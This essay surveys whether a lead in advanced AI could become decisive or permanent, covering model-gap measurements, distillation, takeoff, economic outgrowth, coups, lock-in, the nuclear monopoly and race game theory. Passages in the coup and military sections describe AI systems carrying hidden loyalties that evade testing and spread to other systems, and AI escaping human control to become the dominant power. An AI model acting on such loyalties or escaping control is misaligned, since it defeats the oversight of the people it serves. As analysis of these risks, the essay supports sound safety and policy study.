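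Both papers reject the idea of a finish line, and Arbel and Tokson grant that a lasting lead, if there is one, would probably come from chips, lithography, data centres and power. The papers disagree about how far a lead in hardware produces a lead in models. So far, a large American lead in hardware has produced only a small one in models. That could change if AI takes over research, because a developer could then add researchers simply by adding compute.

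### What wears it down

Ideas spread quickly in AI, partly because researchers publish them and partly because a product shows that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about how it built o1, but competitors now knew the approach worked and could put their effort into it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model.

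Staff who change employers also pass on knowledge of the many small decisions that papers leave out. Thieves could take the model itself. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI models are easier to steal than nuclear secrets held in government facilities, because the models sit in networked data centres owned by private companies. A stolen model would give a follower the result of months of work in a day, but the follower would still need enough compute to run it.

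Some leads have lasted despite all this. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet lithography used in ASML's machines, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Success in those fields depends on factories, suppliers and know-how that nobody can fully write down. AI depends on similar slow-spreading knowledge for its chips, but the knowledge used to build models spreads quickly.

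In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower's model picks up many of the stronger model's behaviors without the follower having to run the experiments that produced them. The stronger model's developer can ban accounts that behave suspiciously, but it has to sell answers to somebody, and a determined buyer can open new accounts. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fake accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges.

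On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported (Reuters, 2026). They have a point, because developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the American objection is to distilling another company's models against its terms of service.

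Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap, whereas two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that distillation from Claude had clearly contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3 model but was "nothing close to the whole story", since the model was also the largest open one so far. If the official is right, American companies could lengthen their lead considerably by policing their customers; otherwise, doing so would set Chinese developers back somewhat, but they would keep advancing.

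Matching a given level of performance also takes less hardware over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. This makes it harder for a leader to remain the only one with a particular ability, but it doesn't necessarily shrink the lead, because the leader can apply the same efficiency gains to far more chips.

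### How large the gaps are

A lead is the time a follower would need to match what the leader can do now, which nobody can observe in advance. Researchers instead measure how long ago the leader could do what the follower can do today.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

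The figure depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. Lags at launch show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

Open-weight models are only a rough proxy for Chinese models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than Kimi. Chinese developers also keep some of their models closed, and Anthropic thinks they are starting to keep their best ones closed.

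Using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at around three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on the index, which would take almost seven months at the frontier's average pace since September 2024 of 14 points a year. The leaders seem to have been moving faster than that average, although new releases come in jumps and the comparison is rough. Mowshowitz observed the same thing about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

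The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older Chinese models and found them similar to closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports an earlier gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

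Public scores probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can tune their models to tests that anyone can download. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public data but eight to ten months behind on tests with private data. Followers also look closer because American companies often spend months testing a model before they release it, while the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot use those months to improve their own scores. According to Interconnects, OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models internally than Z.ai and Moonshot do.

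Anyone who has a model's weights also needs enough hardware to run them. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months in September 2026, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. But its recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fitted on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, as Tom's Hardware noted, and the best that fitted on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below.

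First place changes often within the leading group. Epoch AI's scores show the record passing from one company to another nine times between March 2023 and June 2026. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held it in that time. Google DeepMind kept it for 16 days in the spring of 2025 and for 23 days at the end of that year. OpenAI held it for about 86 percent of the period because it usually regained the record soon after losing it.

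Many of these changes are too small to mean much. Claude Fable 5 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 by less than one point, while each model's range of uncertainty was about six points wide. Which model leads can also depend on the subject. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. For anyone worried about AI that builds better AI, software engineering may be the more important score.

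In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 displaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis index (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). The two leading models on Epoch AI's index that month were Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Step 2 is therefore much more likely to hold for the three companies together than for any one of them. Someone who backs a single company because it is ahead today has little assurance that it will still lead in a year.

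### What three months could be worth

A three-month lead may be too short to matter if progress is steady, but automated research could widen it. For example, a leader and a follower might each make one month of ordinary progress per month, with the leader three months ahead. The leader's models then become good enough to automate its research, which becomes four times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same level three months later, the leader has made another twelve months of ordinary progress, so its lead has grown to twelve months.

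What happens next depends on how well the follower can automate. The table gives the distance between the two in months of ordinary progress.

| Months since the leader automated | Follower also becomes four times faster | Follower becomes only twice as fast | Follower never automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 18 | 21 |
| 12 | 12 | 30 | 39 |

If the follower automates equally well, the distance stops growing at twelve months of ordinary progress. The follower then covers that distance in three months, so its lag in calendar time stays at three months. The same is true if automation comes gradually. If L(t) is the leader's level at time t and the follower repeats the leader's path three months later, the follower's level is L(t − 3), and the distance between them is whatever the leader achieved in its latest three months. A method like Raschka's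 would show a constant lag of about three months even as the difference in capability quadrupled.

In the other two columns, the lead also grows in calendar time. At the end of the first year, a follower that is only twice as fast would need fifteen more months to reach the level the leader has already reached. A shortage of compute could limit a follower to that speed, since automated researchers need chips both to run and to do experiments. Anthropic has this mechanism in mind when it describes compute as compounding into a durable lead.

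The fourfold speed-up is an assumption, and a smaller speed-up would matter much less. If automation made research 50 percent faster, a three-month lead would amount to four and a half months of research at the old pace. The leader might also slow down again first, as it runs into harder problems or waits for new data centres, which would let the follower catch up part of the way. Or the follower might steal or distil the automated researcher and get its own speed-up sooner. The example does show that the value of a lead depends on how fast the leader is moving and whether the follower will be able to move as fast, as well as on its length in months.

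### Inventing a technology or spreading it

All of this assumes that a lead in models matters most. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this for countries. The book is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which improve over a long period and come to be used in almost every industry. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy gains the most from it, whether or not that country made the breakthrough or dominates the industry that sells it.

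Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the strongest economy, partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who brought machine tools into one industry after another. In the 1980s Japan seemed about to overtake the United States through its success in consumer electronics and memory chips. It did not, and Ding argues this was because American companies used computers across more of the economy, helped by universities that taught software skills to many more people.

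If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months at the frontier would matter little for national power. The important institutions would be technical colleges, standards bodies and ordinary companies that have to reorganise their work, few of which are counted among the actors with an early position. Anthropic partly agrees. Its paper treats domestic adoption as a separate front in the competition and warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster across its economy and security services.

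Usage figures are somewhat encouraging for China. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, by volume of text processed, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The figures are evidence of which models developers find cheap and good enough. They are weaker evidence of how widely China is spreading AI through its own economy, which is what matters for Ding's argument, because an American company that runs a Chinese model is spreading AI through the American economy.

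Ding's cases also unfolded over decades, as people learned how to use the technology. People had to redesign factories to make good use of electric motors, whereas AI that does skilled work may be able to help with its own adoption. A leader that first applies AI to AI research would also not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt it. Ding's theory is therefore more likely to hold if the transition takes a generation than if the important decisions come within a few years.

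## When a lead becomes decisive or permanent

To determine how the transition to advanced AI turns out, an actor with an early lead would have to turn that lead into dominance and then make the dominance last. Even a large lead may not let an actor control its rivals. The United States leads China in AI chips, but it could not make Chinese companies buy the H200 when Beijing preferred Chinese hardware. Dominance can also be temporary. Napoleon dominated most of continental Europe, but only for a few years.

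### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" and set the bar at "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). An actor meets this definition if it could dominate the world, whether or not it chooses to. This is a demanding standard. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, because the dominant actor may also have to be safe from every attack. North Korea, for example, can threaten to destroy a foreign city that it could not govern.

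Some later writers include permanence in the definition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper about how other countries might react if the United States were about to get advanced AI first, requires the actor to be able to keep its position indefinitely. Bostrom's definition is more useful here because it leaves open how long the dominance would last.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone follows because those who follow it favour one another. It may contain many different people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

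An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to create a singleton or choose not to. Countries of equal strength could also create one by agreement. Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form eventually, and he saw a benefit in its ability to stop arms races and other problems that independent states cannot solve. But if it went bad, so would the whole civilisation. When a single state ruins itself today, others can overtake it, its people can emigrate, and reformers can point to better-run countries. People under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies.

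### Why a fast takeoff favours one project

A takeoff is the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom modelled its speed as the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. As the AI gets better, it supplies more of that effort itself, and at the "crossover" it contributes more than everyone else combined. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that he concluded the takeoff would probably be fast or moderate, though he did not rule out a slow one. The summary finds his argument unpersuasive.

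Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) reports, from the book *Superintelligence*, that the leader in past races for important technologies was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, a leader with that head start will almost certainly finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will advance together, and none may get far enough ahead to dominate the others.

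Bostrom used an example to show that a takeoff of moderate speed could still produce one winner. The takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its closest rival. The leader therefore reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. It could use those three months to disable the rival's project or otherwise prevent it from catching up.

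Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in a 2014 contribution to Grace's summary that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. By the same calculation, a developer that spends $50 billion a year, about what OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, would need a 200-fold increase. That is still an enormous jump, but the growth of the leading companies has weakened the objection.

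Grace raised a different difficulty. A company might sell copies of its AI to thousands of customers, who use them for their own ends. Together those copies might be far more capable than humanity without giving the company power over anyone. Most technologies have turned out that way. An AI company also needs its customers' money and other people's chips and electricity, so it may not be able to keep its best models to itself for long.

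A slow takeoff doesn't rule out a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo (2019) argued this by analogy with historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. One country or company could stay ahead for years and use the time to build up its economy, its armed forces or its control over the state.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In a Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Tom Davidson describes how the country that leads in AI could grow until its economy is far larger than all the others combined, without using aggression or breaking international rules.

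The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) examined whether AI could raise that rate to 30 percent, at which output doubles every two to three years. If one actor started with 30 percent of world output and grew at that rate while everyone else continued at 3 percent, it would reach a 90 percent share in about 13 years. Its output would start at 30/70 of everyone else's and have to reach nine times theirs, a 21-fold increase in a ratio that rises each year by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. The others would by then produce almost half as much again as when they started, but their share of world output would have fallen from 70 to 10 percent.

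The result depends on how much of the leader's technology the others manage to copy:

| Growth in the rest of the world | Leader's share after 10 years | Time until the leader has 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 81 percent | 13 years |
| 10 percent a year | 69 percent | 18 years |
| 20 percent a year | 49 percent | 38 years |
| 3 percent for five years, then 30 percent | 58 percent | Never |

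In the last row, the followers copy everything five years late, and the leader's share stops rising as soon as the copying starts. But Davidson thinks growth might not settle at a fixed rate. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output, so its growth rate rises with the size of its economy. Davidson uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback.

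If k is 0.001, an economy of 60 units initially grows 6 percent a year and one of 40 units grows 4 percent. After ten years they reach 150 and 67 units, and after fifteen years 600 and 100. The larger economy's share of the total rises from 60 to 86 percent, even though its technology is no better than the smaller one's. The equation can describe only part of this growth, because it gives the larger economy infinite output before the end of the seventeenth year. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect such an acceleration.

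Trade among other countries makes it harder for a leader to outgrow them. If every country had the technology and the others traded freely among themselves, the larger economy would grow faster, so a country could outgrow the rest only if it started with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks its lead in AI could raise that share above half, citing the eightfold rise in Britain's share during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

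No country can make everything it needs. A country that cut off trade would have to relearn what companies like ASML have learned over decades, and Davidson imagines its output falling to a third of its earlier level for a time. A government might accept that loss if its economy were doubling every year and would soon recover.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously than any other objection. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn most by selling their services to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only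 with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Export controls on chips are a modest start. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay replied that spies and imitators work at human speed, so they might fall further behind if AI sped up the leader's research enough.

A single company would find it much harder to overtake the rest of the world. In Davidson's example, the company gets hold of $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. Its physical capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion, to pass the rest of the world's $400 trillion. Davidson first estimated a doubling time of about a year just after the arrival of AI that can do all human work, but later added that more advanced AI might make faster growth plausible.

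### Military superiority

Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. Nuclear powers deter one another because each could strike back after being attacked, using submarines and mobile missile launchers that an attacker cannot all find. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that much better AI could locate and destroy these weapons, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. A state with either ability could attack or threaten its rivals without fearing retaliation.

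Neutralising a rival's nuclear arsenal would require near-perfect results. If a defence stops 99 percent of incoming warheads and the rival launches 300, about three get through, and the chance that at least one does is 95 percent. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that the rival's countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Others think spies would soon cancel any advantage. A superior design is also of little use until somebody builds it in quantity, which takes time.

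The rival can act during that time. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, governments that expect to lose their sovereignty might accept the risk of nuclear war to keep it. This makes military dominance hard to reach, because the leader would have to become safe from retaliation before its rivals saw this coming. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger. Fear of a first strike could still make both quick to attack in a crisis, even if neither could carry one out successfully.

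Rendall and colleagues also question whether the winning state would stay in charge. If people lost control of the superintelligence that gave them their advantage, the AI could become the dominant power instead.

### Seizing power from within

A small group could also take over a state that others have made powerful. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI much more capable than that of 2025 would make coups easier, even in established democracies. Rulers today depend on other people. Soldiers may refuse to fire, officials may stall and workers may strike, so anyone planning a coup has to persuade enough of them to cooperate.

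The report identifies three risk factors. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone could give AI systems a hidden loyalty that testers fail to detect, and those systems could pass it on to other systems. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts in strategy, weapons design and hacking. Personal and hidden loyalties become dangerous mainly when governments and armies rely on AI, while exclusive access could arise inside a company that hasn't yet released its best model.

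A coup could begin without a plan. In one of the report's scenarios, a country in a tense standoff with a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state. In the rush, nobody settles which takes priority, so the robots may carry out an illegal order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about systems that do whatever their leader asks. Judge Katsas raised the opposite concern in the Anthropic case, that a system might refuse to fight. Training a system to reject illegal orders makes a coup harder, but a commander must also be able to trust it to follow lawful ones.

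Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers audit their models for hidden loyalties and share their best capabilities with several independent bodies, and that armies buy AI from more than one supplier. They think such measures could make the risk very low. Developers have already adopted some rules. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how much language models help users who want to shift power, notes that Anthropic's policy forbids assisting the illegitimate concentration of power. Such a rule restrains customers more than the company's executives, who can change it.

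Power could also concentrate without a coup. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a country where elections continue and voters are getting richer, but a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, gives another example, in which a developer makes its AI widely available but captures almost all the economic benefit. Such changes would be harder to resist than a coup because there may be no single moment when people can see that something has gone wrong.

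Taking over one country gives a group power over the world only if that country dominates the others. A coup in the country that leads in AI could therefore matter far more than one elsewhere. It could also remove an obstacle to that country outgrowing the rest of the world economically, since a ruler who controls the whole government can block profitable sales abroad more easily than an elected one.

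### What could make the result last

Lock-in means that some feature of the world becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it more exactly in *AGI and Lock-in*. A feature is locked in at a given time if people had good reason to be uncertain about its long-run form before then, and far fewer possibilities have any real chance afterwards. Under this definition, the world can still change after a lock-in. If a war permanently decided which of two countries would lead the world, the winner might rewrite its laws many times, but outcomes that only the loser would have pursued would no longer be achievable.

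William MacAskill, a philosopher, quotes the definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) but finds the word "lock-in" awkward because it suggests that nobody could change a locked-in society. Its rulers might be able to change it but never want to.

History seems to count against anything lasting that long, since empires fall and values change. MacAskill replies that technology could remove the causes of these changes one by one. Rulers die, and their successors want different things. Inventions and natural disasters upset the existing order, leaders make mistakes, subjects rebel, and foreign rivals interfere.

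Advanced AI could deal with several of these at once. Following *AGI and Lock-in*, MacAskill describes a dominant power that trains an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, and gives it authority over the police and army. The power stores copies of the AI in many places so that no accident can destroy it. As working versions learn and change, the original checks that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing back Madison and Hamilton whenever a court has to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's AI was trained to do.

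Other mechanisms in the essay don't require a fixed constitution. People who live indefinitely, or leave exact digital copies of themselves, could keep their power and values. Those who design their successors, whether AI or human, could make those successors content with the existing order. If defence became much easier than attack, a stable balance of power could preserve the division of territory and resources that existed when it began. This might matter most in space, where the first groups to settle other star systems could hold them for as long as they liked.

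Rulers need not have all this technology from the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. If the risk of losing power stays at 10 percent per period, the government has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten periods, or a little over 10,000 years, and will eventually lose power. If it halves the risk each period, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, its chance of never losing power is about 81 percent. For rule to be permanent, the risk per period must therefore keep shrinking quickly, even as the periods get longer.

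The AI-enforced constitution also has weak points. It depends on engineers being able to give an AI exactly the goals they intend, and any mistake will appear in every copy. The AI must also apply the constitution to situations that its drafters never imagined. Comparing the AI with the original would show whether it had changed, but not whether the original's judgement was good. People who disliked the result might find ways around it before the regime closed them all off.

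In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that lock-in would last "forever". He estimates that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. He also worries that a central authority strong enough to prevent lock-in by limiting competition between values could itself stop change. For people deciding what to do about AI now, even a thousand-year regime would be effectively permanent. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. He presents this as a judgement, not a result derived from a model.

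### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but it never turned that lead into control of the world. The lead was in the most destructive weapon ever made, and it lasted 49 months, many times longer than today's leads in AI models.

The United States tried to turn its lead in atomic weapons into a treaty. In December 1945 it agreed with the Soviet Union and Britain to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal then drafted a plan for international control, which left out enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of Moscow. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, added enforcement to the plan. On June 14, 1946, he proposed that violators face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security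 Council could veto, according to OSTI's *International control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards.

The order of the steps was crucial. The United States offered to give up its weapons in stages, as each part of the control system began working. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union objected that Washington could use its monopoly to coerce everyone else in the meantime. But if the United States had disarmed first, it could not have checked whether anyone else was building a bomb. The Soviet Union was building one, using secrets its spies had taken from Los Alamos, as the Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts.

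The commission approved the Baruch Plan at the end of 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it in the Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) attributes the Soviet opposition to Stalin's refusal to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty or a deal that might lock in America's advantage even briefly. Neither Truman nor Baruch would compromise. A growing number of American officials, including General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, thought the country could and should keep its nuclear monopoly.

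Bostrom recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured launching or threatening a first strike against the Soviet Union. Nobody knows whether this would have worked. One participant in Grace's reading group argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its few bombs and quickly making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that Stalin might have responded by taking the rest of Europe. The United States was certainly ahead, but it may never have had a decisive strategic advantage.

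Much of this could happen again with AI. A leader that offers to share control on terms that preserve its lead should expect its rival to refuse. The rival will go on working in secret while it negotiates, and some people on the leading side will prefer the lead to any agreement. The monopoly also shows that a government can have a great military advantage and hold back from using it, though a single case is weak evidence of what another government would do.

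The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest where AI could do things that a bomb cannot. A bomb could not design a better bomb, so the American lead did not widen by itself. If AI sped up its own development, a rival four years behind might be unable to catch up. Nuclear weapons could destroy Soviet cities but could not police them, run their factories or keep their people loyal. Advanced AI might do all three, which would make it much more useful to someone who wanted to rule people rather than only threaten them.

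An AI monopoly is also less likely because several competing companies build frontier AI and sell access to it around the world, whereas the US government controlled all the American bombs and sold none. That could change if the US centralised development. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get advanced AI first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need it to reduce other risks, because whoever controlled it would have no rival at home.

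## How a race changes what each competitor chooses

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, but a company that leads in AI today has rivals weeks or months behind it. It must decide how much time it can spend on safety before one of them overtakes it. Step 3 of the argument is that this pressure takes away choices the competitors would otherwise have. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps determine when that is true.

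### A race between teams that can skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that many later studies start from, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

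μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 4, a very capable team can take every precaution and still beat a weak team that takes none. If μ is 0.1, almost any team can win by taking fewer precautions.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's success than its own. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, while a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

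The case in which everyone knows everyone's capability is the easiest to work out. Suppose the best team is ahead of the second by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. If the second team holds back, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and leaves it with 1 − e, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. The second team therefore holds back as long as

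s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, a leader with the same lead chooses 0.6. If two teams are exactly level, whichever wins will have taken no precautions, even though both would have preferred a safe race.

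### Why more information can make the race more dangerous

The other two cases assume that teams know less. If they know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be less safe if it did, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take greater risks. In both cases, a team chooses complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

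The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Only its own | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Everyone's | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row. More teams increase the danger here, mainly because the two best teams are then likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. When skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

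The zero in the table is sensitive to the level of enmity, because it lies exactly at the point where two ignorant teams stop being fully safe. At an enmity of 0.6, their risk is already 17 percent. More generally, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. A leader that can see a rival just behind has to respond, but a team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't tell whether cutting corners would help. If μ is 4 and enmity is 1, two teams run no risk when they know nothing, an 8 percent risk when they know only their own capability and a 23 percent risk when they also know their rival's.

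Frontier companies learn a good deal about one another from public benchmarks, and their best AI systems often perform almost equally well. In the model, such companies would have very little room for caution. But the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so its percentages are not forecasts.

### What the model leaves out

The model has no regulator, and adding one would change the result considerably. If the law required a safety level of at least 0.5 and everyone obeyed, the second team could not go below that to overtake the leader. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 could then choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.3. Even if neither team had a lead, both would keep to 0.5.

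The teams cannot make binding agreements either. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries or merge, but they do not model how. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends the model with an agreement in which companies pledge to share very large profits. Sharing makes losing less bad, much as lower enmity does. In this version, firms that know one another's capabilities will often accept a wider range of such agreements than firms that do not. So information that makes an unregulated race more dangerous can also make an agreement easier to reach.

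Every team in the model also moves only once, whereas a company in a real race can slow down a little, watch its rivals and change its mind. The teams all have the same enmity towards one another and the same willingness to take risks, so the model cannot represent a particularly careful or ruthless team. It can show how a narrow lead pushes any team towards danger, which supports step 3, but it cannot test step 5, the claim that the actors' own values and care change the outcome.

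### Three games that look like a race

Supporters of racing often describe the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct this argument in *Against racing to AGI* and reject it. They argue that its supporters overestimate what the winner gains and overlook that racing makes rivals more likely to race too.

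*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, models the race as a game whose type depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains as much as the other loses. If the builder loses control, both suffer a disaster. If both sides build, each is equally likely to finish first.

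For example, winning could be worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90. The table gives one side's average payoff. The first two columns of numbers assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The last column assumes that every AI built carries a separate risk of disaster.

| This side | Other side | 5 percent risk | 20 percent risk | 20 percent risk from each AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
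| Builds | Pauses | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Pauses | Builds | −14 | −26 | −26 |
| Builds | Builds | −4.5 | −18 | −32.4 |

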